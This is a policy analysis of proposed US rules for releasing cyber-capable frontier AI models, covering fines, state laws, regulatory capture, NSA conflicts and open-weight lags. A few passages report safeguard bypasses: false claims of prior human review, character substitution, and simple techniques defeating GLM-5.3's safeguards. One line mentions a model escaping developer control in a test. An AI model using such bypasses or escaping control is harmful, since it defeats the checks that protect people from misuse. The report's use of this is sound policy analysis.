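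Testing can still make a model safer, even if it can't certify the model as safe. CAISI's work with Anthropic showed that users could get past safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters, and Anthropic fixed both problems. SecureWorld notes that CAISI's evaluations mostly concern ordinary computer systems, not the equipment that runs buildings and factories. A water utility would therefore learn little about its pumps from a test on a simulated office network. A readiness condition would need different examiners, because CAISI tests models and does not inspect hospitals.

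Outside evaluators could share the work, but safety claims still rest on tests by developers themselves or by assessors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* recommends that developers also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would have to state its assumptions and remaining doubts. A safety case would save a small agency a lot of work, but officials who can't repeat the important experiments would have to take much of the evidence on trust.

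### Would breaking the rule pay?

A fine has to be large to matter to a frontier developer. Suppose Heron would earn its developer $20 million a day in profit. Releasing it 60 days early would bring in $1.2 billion. A fine of $1 million a day, the figure in the two older Senate bills, would total $60 million over the same period. That is 5 percent of the gain, and a company could treat it as a fee for early release.

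A fine equal to everything the company earned from the early release would take away the direct profit, although the company might keep the customers it had won from rivals. The fine has to be larger for violations that are easy to hide, such as loosening a safeguard. If officials catch one in five of these violations, the fine has to exceed five times the gain to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average.

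An injunction, a court order to stop, would do more against a hosted model. In June Anthropic switched off two models on the day it received the government's directive, so a developer can comply within hours. A company that ignored a judge would face escalating penalties for contempt. But an injunction can't bring back weights that people have already downloaded, so the law has to deter developers from publishing them in the first place. This is the best argument for criminal penalties on executives, as in Romney's bill, because a company can pay a fine out of revenue but an executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

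Losing government contracts seems a weaker threat. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court for months over its supply-chain label rather than lower its guardrails, though a smaller company that sold mainly to the government might have given in. Ending contracts also deprives the government of a tool it may want for defending its own networks.

### What state laws already require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, came first. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, its approach is to let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give government bodies the means to check it.

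California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

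In one respect this law covers more than a release condition would, because large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. But its definition of an incident is narrow. A model's escape from its developer's control generally counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a test in which a model broke into a company's network and hurt nobody might not count. Singer and colleagues write that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

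None of this requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Heron's developer could publish an accurate report that Heron writes excellent exploits and start selling the model the same day. It would break California's law by lying in the report or ignoring its own framework, but not by releasing a dangerous model.

Requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks can still matter, because it lets a state investigate alleged violations. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity, and critics allege that OpenAI deployed it without certain safeguards that the category required. But developers can avoid such disputes by writing vaguer frameworks, which is a weakness of letting companies set their own standards.

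AEI calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Singer and colleagues add that transparency produces evidence for later policy. Both arguments are sound, and Congress would need that evidence to choose a sensible threshold for a release condition.

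## Whom would the rule favour, and could it be abused?

If officials can hold back a model worth billions of dollars, people will try to influence the decision. Some companies will want rules that their rivals find harder to meet, and some officials will want to help a friend or punish a critic.

### Capture and political abuse

Economists call the first problem regulatory capture, which means that a regulator's decisions are steered toward the interests of those it regulates. George Stigler's classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. According to Stigler, companies want subsidies, limits on new competitors, control over substitute products, and help with fixing prices. When he wrote, for example, US aviation regulators had not allowed any new major airline since 1938.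 Companies often get their way because a rule may be worth millions to each of a few firms but cost each customer only a few dollars, so only the firms have much reason to organise.

In political abuse, officials steer release decisions for their own ends, and companies may be the victims. Remedies for political abuse can make capture by companies worse, and vice versa. A regulator that answers closely to the president is harder for companies to capture but easier for the president to misuse. Strong rights of appeal protect companies from vindictive officials, but they also help reckless companies resist officials who are acting honestly.

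Both problems grow with the amount of discretion that officials have. Once a law says which models it covers, a 90-day waiting period leaves them little to decide. A model test requires them to judge how much hacking skill is too much, while a readiness condition requires them to judge whether whole sectors are prepared. An official who wanted to delay a model could always cite another hospital with unpatched systems. Congress could reduce that risk by having officials certify that hospitals are ready for a level of capability instead of a named model. The finding would then apply to every developer at that level, so it would be hard to use against only one.

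### Compliance costs and who writes the rules

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that release rules help large developers because they can afford the lawyers, lobbyists and public relations staff that a regulated market rewards, while a startup has to take the money from research. If testing, secure facilities and legal work cost $10 million for each model, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it on each model, while one with revenue of $20 million would spend half.

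Most of the proposed rules wouldn't apply to the second developer, though, because their threshold is 10^26 training operations, which a small startup couldn't pay for. The argument is stronger against a threshold based on tested skill, such as the one in Executive Order 14409, because a small security company might train a modest model that excelled only at hacking.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the August framework exempts lower-cost open models, which spares some smaller rivals. But the largest closed developers saw the framework first. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that leading AI companies were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". According to Stan, more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation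 and the Center for Democracy and Technology, later argued that keeping the framework secret entrenches the biggest companies. A developer that knows how the review works can plan a launch around it instead of guessing.

A test like the one in Romney's bill could also protect companies already in the market, because officials could block Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, while rivals kept selling models that were just as capable. A fair test would apply to existing models too.

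A readiness condition could have the opposite effect. Suppose Heron's developer waits ten months for hospitals to repair their systems, and a rival finishes an equally capable model the day after officials certify them. The rival could release its model at once. Developers might then prefer to finish second, which would slow the race somewhat but disadvantage whichever company had been most open about its progress.

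Anthropic's draft bill shows how a developer can try to shape the rules. The draft relies on independent evaluators, but according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), they could certify themselves and would face no licensing standards. The developer could also pay its evaluator, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

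The draft would also make it difficult for the government to argue its case. A court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim concludes that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns.

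Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied for the company. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", but that the bar for using it must not be so high that officials never do. He said Anthropic had taken its thresholds for harm from California law and was willing to reconsider them. The company would also revise the part of the bill that overrides state laws, to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators.

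The reply is reasonable about the danger of abuse, which Anthropic had experienced more directly than any of its critics. It doesn't answer Bullock's objection, because even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the developer still chooses whether to hire the evaluator again. The draft also differs from the kind of capture that Stigler emphasised, because it would do little to keep new competitors out. Its main benefit to Anthropic would be a weaker regulator, which would also benefit other developers.

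Publicity made a difference. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and within four days Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite part of the text. Critics can't press for changes to the August framework in the same way, because it was still hidden in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

### Who gets early access

A security company that becomes a trusted partner can repair its own software early and also build products with the model while competitors wait. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says partner status may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

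Most of the organisations given access have been large American companies. Anthropic's Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to 200 by June, but R Street Institute writes that it heavily favoured large and well-known companies. It adds that many of the defenders OpenAI chose for GPT-5.5-Cyber were also on Anthropic's list. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that roughly 100 organisations had access through the government's process by early August, with no published criteria for eligibility. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, calls this "industrial policy without accountability" and expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups to lack the standing to negotiate for access.

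Less is known about who asked and was turned away, because officials have published no list of applicants. The clearest case involves US allies. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration was blocking them from the most powerful models. Some American members of Glasswing also had to wait for access to Mythos 5 after Commerce restored it for the first group in June.

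Developers originally chose the partners, but sources told CNBC in July that this had changed, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One said that future programmes like Glasswing would need explicit government approval for each partner. Another said that the White House would use Gold Eagle, the administration's new clearinghouse for software flaws, to decide which companies could use new models. A White House official denied this, saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

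The denial doesn't fit the June launches. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that officials approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 and for the return of Mythos 5. But two cases from one month don't show how officials have handled launches since.

The more a new model improves on existing ones, the more an organisation loses by being left out. The R Street Institute argues that attackers already have tools nearly as good as Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, a test of whether models can reproduce real software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and the older, publicly available Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent. The security startup Aisle gave eight cheap open-weight models the code containing a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight detected it.

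Aisle's test was much easier than the original search, because Mythos first had to find the right code in an entire operating system. R Street also uses the result to support two claims that are in tension. If cheap models are nearly as good, restricting Mythos does little to stop attackers, but a company that isn't a partner doesn't lose much either. If exclusion leaves that company badly exposed, Mythos must be much better than the alternatives, and keeping it from attackers matters more.

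Exclusion may also draw attention to non-partners' code. The independent researchers in Mosk's study who turned to that code helped the companies that could handle the extra reports, but criminals could turn to it too.

There can be good reasons to favour large companies. A repair by Microsoft protects far more people than a repair by one hospital, and the hospital may have nobody who can use the model. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest choosing partners either by how many organisations they protect or by the consequences if attackers disable them. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends judging both how critical a defender is and how securely it could use the model.

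A small water utility would score high on importance but low on ability, so officials might instead give Heron to a security company that looks after 300 such utilities. That choice would be defensible, and publishing the criteria would let other security companies ask why they weren't chosen.

### Approval as a reward or a punishment

A president who can approve releases could hurt a company just by delaying one. If Heron would earn $20 million a day in profit, as assumed in the previous section, a 30-day delay would cost its developer $600 million. Officials could ask for another month of testing, and the developer would struggle to prove a political motive.

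Groups on both the left and the right worry that the rule could be abused. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, predicts that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power" for some later administration. Conner's article for the Center for American Progress makes a longer argument, some parts of which are much better supported than others.

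Several parts of the argument that the rule could be abused rest on events, mainly the Pentagon's supply-chain label, over which courts have disagreed, and the June export controls on Anthropic's models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the administration singled out Anthropic as a public example. It also notes that President Trump declared the company no longer a national security threat after a G7 meeting with business leaders. That declaration doesn't seem to have come from a technical evaluation.

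Other parts are hypothetical. Conner suggests that an administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. It could approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested and hold back a competitor's. It could also demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release. Conner presents no evidence that any of this has happened, but argues that under secret rules, outsiders would have no way to know if it did.

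The order against Anthropic may not have been punishment. Two weeks later, officials also restricted OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the administration. Still, OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a legal order, and no public standard explains the difference. The evidence shows that officials had the means to punish a company and, in Anthropic's case, a possible motive, but not that punishment was the reason for the export controls.

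### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA both attacks foreign networks and defends American ones. A zero-day in common software helps it attack only while the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, but defending American networks requires telling the maker. Early access to a model that finds zero-days therefore gives the agency a conflict of interest.

The United States has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a zero-day reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat passes the report to the other agencies involved, and each normally has five business days to agree or object to the first agency's recommendation. A board settles disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from the intelligence agencies,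 the military and civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury. They weigh how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how useful it is for intelligence. If they choose to disclose the flaw, an agency tells the software's maker, within seven business days where possible. They reconsider the flaws they keep secret every year.

The 2017 WannaCry attack shows the harm that can result when a government keeps a software flaw secret. The NSA had exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before its tool for doing so leaked. Microsoft issued a patch in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it by May, when attackers used the leaked tool to spread WannaCry. The attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw early on, those hospitals would have had years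 to install a patch instead of two months.

Officials would also struggle to review as many flaws as a model like Mythos finds. In the 2023 fiscal year, the US government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, including ten that agencies had earlier decided to keep, but didn't say how many it kept secret. If the NSA found 1,000 zero-days with Heron in its first month, the board would face about 25 times as many flaws as the government disclosed that year. Officials would have to decide in batches or leave most of the flaws unrepaired while awaiting a decision.

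The charter exempts flaws that the government learns about under agreements that restrict disclosure, such as a confidentiality agreement with a company. Depending on the terms of the government's agreement with Heron's developer, the NSA might argue that some of the model's findings never had to go to the board.

The NSA's conflict of interest extends beyond individual flaws. Once Heron is on general release, anyone can use it to find the zero-days the NSA is keeping secret, which would then lose value. The agency would therefore have a reason unrelated to safety to ask for a longer review. Under the executive order, it also helps to decide which models qualify for review, and it could prefer partners whose software it doesn't need to break into. There is no public evidence that the NSA has let these interests influence its handling of an AI model.

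The agency also has good reasons to disclose. American companies and the government run much of the software in which a model would find flaws, and a flaw that one model can find probably won't stay secret for long. The faster other countries' models improve, the less an unreported zero-day is worth to the NSA. But removing the conflict is better than relying on the agency to choose disclosure every time.

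### What happened with drugs and aircraft

The best evidence on deadlines comes from drug regulation. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted targets for finishing most reviews, initially 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority ones.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning (the FDA's most serious kind) and 3.3 times the odds of having a dosage form discontinued by the maker.

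These estimates are imprecise because companies withdraw few drugs. The 95 percent confidence interval for safety withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be small or very large. FDA staff also disputed the analysis in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors in their data but kept their main conclusion. In a larger 2012 analysis, Carpenter and three other researchers again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

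The deadlines may not have caused all of these problems. A drug with a worrying safety record takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline whatever the reviewers do. But the 2012 study also found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation, when reviewers discuss such safety concerns.

An AI law would probably put reviewers under more pressure than the FDA's reviewers face. The FDA's deadlines are targets, and a drug doesn't go on sale automatically when the agency misses one. Under Romney's bill, a developer could have released its model if the deadline passed without a decision. An overworked office might approve a doubtful model just before the deadline, or let the deadline pass so that nobody had to sign anything.

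The Boeing 737 MAX shows a different danger, that a regulator may rely too heavily on the company it regulates. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of respondents who did this approval work reported possible undue pressure.

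The FAA had a practical reason to delegate, because Boeing had far more engineers who understood the plane. But delegating left the agency dependent on Boeing for information about the flight-control software that later contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about that software.

CAISI would be in a weaker position than the FAA was, with a budget that might pay for 40 people. It would have to rely on developers to explain their models, and perhaps on evaluators the developers paid. Unlike Boeing's employees, those evaluators would work for separate companies, but whether that made them independent would depend on who hired them.

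### Which remedies would work?

Published criteria would help most with the choice of trusted partners, because applicants could see whether they qualified and journalists could check the list of partners against the criteria. De Mooy disputes the usual objection that publishing a threshold for cyber-capable models would reveal secrets or help developers avoid it. Export rules for encryption, De Mooy notes, long had public limits, such as key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the test secret. Published criteria would do less to prevent capture, because large developers would still help write them.

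Written reasons would make political abuse harder to hide. De Mooy would limit officials to a fixed set of outcomes, such as release, release with conditions, or a delay of set length to gather evidence, and require them to explain each decision in writing. An official who wanted to punish Heron's developer would have to invent a technical reason that experts could check. If officials excused the same weakness in Heron's rival a month later, the developer could compare the two explanations.

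A deadline would stop officials from punishing a company by never deciding. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model after the deadline unless the government cites a specific legal power to keep restricting it. The drug evidence suggests that this protection has a drawback. A law could reduce it by allowing one short extension, for a stated reason, and by giving the agency enough staff to finish most reviews early. It could also require a second review of any model approved in the final days, although a hosted model would be much easier to withdraw than downloadable weights.

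A developer could challenge a block in court, but the timing of the court's decision matters. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Mowshowitz would let officials take a dangerous model down first and argue the case afterwards. For a cyber-capable model, Mowshowitz has the better argument, since attackers could find many flaws during a week of hearings. A compromise would let officials block a model for 14 days on their own authority and require a court order after that. An unjustified 14-day block might cost Heron's developer $280 million, which is serious but much less than an indefinite block would cost.

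The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override a restriction, but this would be difficult if the president supported the restriction. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has generally been able to overturn an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Using several evaluators would make it harder for one company or official to control the result. If two independent teams each had a 30 percent chance of missing a way around Heron's safeguards, both would miss it 9 percent of the time. A second evaluation would also expose a political decision, for example if American officials called a model too dangerous and British testers found nothing unusual. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute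 until American officials had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Britain could still test the models afterward, but perhaps too late to affect the American decision. According to Conner, it is unclear whether the August framework prevents sharing with foreign governments.

Having several evaluators won't help if the developer can pick the most lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, describes a field experiment that tested a solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other teams recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that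 a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. Rechecking AI evaluations would be harder, because they involve more judgment than measuring smoke, but random assignment and central payment would answer much of Bullock's objection to Anthropic's draft.

The central fund would need money that neither developers nor the White House could easily withhold. A levy of $20 million a year on each of five large developers would raise $100 million, the budget Sexton wants for CAISI. Congress has to renew the fees that drug companies pay the FDA every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance targets with industry before each renewal, which gives the companies influence over how they are regulated. A permanent levy, with the amount set by law, would leave developers less to bargain over. It wouldn't protect CAISI's director from the White House, so the law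 would also need to limit the reasons for dismissing the director. The Supreme Court has become less willing to accept such limits.

The simplest remedy for the NSA is to separate testing from spying. NSA experts could help CAISI judge how well Heron hacks, but officials would have to send every flaw they found with early access straight to the software's maker through CISA. The NSA would lose some intelligence, though only from flaws that others might find once the model was public. If Congress wanted exceptions, it could require the NSA to report each one to an inspector general and the intelligence committees. A fixed limit on the government's time with the model would also stop the NSA from extending a review to protect its own exploits.

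None of these remedies would fully deal with informal government requests. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after such a request, so there was no order for a court to review and no decision that required written reasons. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of Anthropic's draft, takes this kind of abuse by threat seriously. A law could require officials to record every request to delay or restrict a model, and to publish the record once the model is released. The request would then become public even if the developer was afraid to complain.

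## Would foreign models and foreign releases defeat the rule?

An American release condition binds only companies that American courts can reach. The government could keep Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, unreleased in California and still protect nobody if attackers can use a similar foreign model or access Heron through another country.

The simplest option for attackers is a comparable foreign model. This weakens every kind of release condition, because they are all meant to keep a capability scarce for a while. A waiting period loses most of its purpose on the day the foreign model comes out. A readiness condition is weakened more because it is likely to last longer. Officials still inspecting water utilities in the tenth month may be protecting them from a model that attackers no longer need. A model test keeps some value, since Heron's safeguards still block misuse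 of Heron, but a serious attacker will pick a model without safeguards. A test like the one in Romney's 2024 bill, which doesn't account for what other models can already do, could even keep Heron off the market while anyone could download its foreign equivalent.

A developer can also launch abroad first, or move there. A law that covers only releases in the United States would let Heron's developer open the service in Singapore without an American test, time limit or finding, and attackers from anywhere could sign up. Congress could instead cover every release by an American company, but a company could avoid that law by becoming a foreign one. In 1999, while US export rules still restricted strong encryption, the security company RSA opened an Australian subsidiary and hired local programmers, whose work those rules didn't cover.

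Frontier developers would find it much harder to move abroad than a few programmers would, because they need enormous data centres and chips that the US government controls. But the longer the delay, the more reason they have to leave. At the $20 million a day in profit assumed earlier for Heron, a 90-day waiting period would cost its developer $1.8 billion, and a readiness condition that lasts 336 days would cost $6.7 billion. A model test with a firm deadline gives a developer less reason to move, unless it expects to fail.

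Finally, if governments make different decisions about a hosted model, users can reach it through another country. A customer in a country that has restricted Heron might connect through a server in one that hasn't, or buy access from a reseller. A waiting period that ends on the same day everywhere avoids this problem. A model test doesn't avoid it if one country's testers pass Heron and another's don't. National readiness conditions are the most vulnerable, because officials might certify that American hospitals are ready and open Heron to Americans, one of whom could then attack a hospital in Ghana.

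Comparable foreign models are the most urgent of these problems, because attackers can already download some very capable ones.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most careful public estimate comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. In 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

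To measure the lag, the institute tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and compared their release dates with those of closed models that had done equally well. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as taking apart a program to see how it works. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. On the 32-step simulated network attack that the institute also used to test Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6.

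These tests have limits. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, and the simulated network had no defenders. When a model stalled, the institute couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't adapt its setup to them.

More seriously for lawmakers, the closed models in these comparisons all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill UK AISI had seen. The institute warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

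In July it looked as if foreign models might take a while to match the best American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. With their safeguards off, the best American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

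The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after Kimi K3 came out. Z.ai had trained the model specifically on cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos Preview's 83.1 percent. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and it gave selected security partners early access. This self-imposed patch window was about as long as the 13 days that GPT-5.6's partners got.

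In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude from their tests that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. If Z.ai kept to its two-week schedule, anyone could download the weights from about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

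Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so tests by others are a useful check on its view. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran its own tests and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The security firm Irregular got a more modest result. GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models.

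Epoch AI combines several cyber benchmarks into one index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 matches the scores the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If those months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, they lead to January or February, before Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from 23 October instead and reach late March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview. Epoch's figure therefore fits Anthropic's view much better when counted from October.

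The results can also differ because whether two models are comparable depends on the task. Commey points out that one model may be able to replace another for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. GLM-5.3 looks closest to Mythos Preview at finding flaws and building exploits, and further behind on long attacks.

Measures of general ability give a shorter lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and that Amazon Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be weaker at hacking than its general ability suggests, because Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's offensive cyber skills (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Skilled users may be able to train some of the hacking ability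 back in once they have the weights.

### Comparing the lag with the window

If the lag is longer than the patch window, defenders have the capability to themselves for the whole window. If it is shorter, attackers get an equivalent model before the window ends, and the rule still keeps Heron from the public for the remaining days. The table shows how much of each window would pass before attackers had a comparable open-weight model, using three of the lags above and counting each lag from the day Heron's partners get access.

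| Patch window | Lag of 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability) | Lag of 143 days (Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3) | Lag of 210 days (UK AISI's longest estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6) | All 13 | All 13 | All 13 |
| 90 days | All 90 | All 90 | All 90 |
| 168 days (Landolt and colleagues, two flaws) | 93 | 143 | All 168 |
| 336 days (nine in ten organisations repaired, at Commey's baseline speed) | 93 | 143 | 210 |

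A 90-day window would remain effective for its full length in every column, though with only three days to spare in the first. A readiness condition that waited for nine in ten organisations would stop having any effect before it ended in every column, and in two it would have no effect for more than half its length. Under Commey's formula, an average lag of five months would cut the chance that defenders finish within 90 days from 42 to about 36 percent.

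Lags between public models can mislead in either direction. They don't cover models that a foreign government keeps for its own hackers, so the window may offer no protection against a state agency long before an equivalent reaches the public. But holding Heron back may also lengthen the lag. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. A developer can't copy Heron this way while only vetted partners can use it.

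Mythos Preview is a poor test of how much Chinese progress depends on such copying. Z.ai produced a rival within 143 days, even though few people outside Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview. But Z.ai could instead have copied GPT-5.5, which had similar skills and which OpenAI was selling access to for most of that time.

A foreign model much weaker than Heron can also reduce the window's benefit. Open-source projects often publish a corrected line of code before users receive the update that contains it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Jaeho Lee, 2026) shows that GLM-5.3 could turn such corrections in Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with GLM-5.3 can therefore watch for the repairs Heron's partners make and attack before the updates arrive, without having to find the flaws first. Software makers can shorten this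 gap by publishing a correction and its update together, which is much easier for a company like Microsoft than for a volunteer project whose code everyone can read.

### Does the skill lie in the model or the pipeline?

A former CISA official has argued that comparing models is the wrong test, because the capability lies in the pipeline, the software around the model, which weaker models can also run. A pipeline might divide a large program into pieces, have a model look for mistakes in each, try to trigger every suspected flaw, and discard the false alarms. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that testing models on their own understates the risk, because the danger comes from the model, its tools and its autonomy together. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, but the argument is plausible.

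A weak model can make up for much of its disadvantage by trying more times. Suppose a strong model has a 50 percent chance of finding a certain flaw in one attempt and a weak model has a 5 percent chance. If the weak model's attempts are independent, 14 of them give it a 51 percent chance. Those 14 attempts can also cost less than the strong model's one. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid an average of $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 14 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $3.92, less than a third of the price of one with Opus 4.5.

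Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that Aisle claimed its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests. A more worrying case came from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, criminals can do serious damage with a model well behind the frontier.

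The main reply is that cost, skill and reliability still matter. Somebody has to build and run the pipeline, and the largest models need powerful hardware. A model with three trillion parameters, the size class of Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.5 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is more than the combined memory of two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. A small-time criminal can rent such machines or pay someone to host the model, but doing so costs money and leaves records.

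Repetition also works only where an attacker can fail without serious consequences. An attacker can test exploits on a private copy of a program thousands of times without anyone noticing, but a failed attempt inside a hospital's network may set off an alarm. If each step of a 32-step attack has a 95 percent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 19 percent of the time. At 99 percent a step, it succeeds 72 percent of the time. A model that seems only slightly better at each step might therefore be far more dangerous over the whole attack.

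Repeated attempts don't help with a task that the weaker model can't do. Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41 on the hardest Chrome exploits, which may be an example of this, but a model with a true success rate as high as 7 percent could also score zero on that many tasks by chance.

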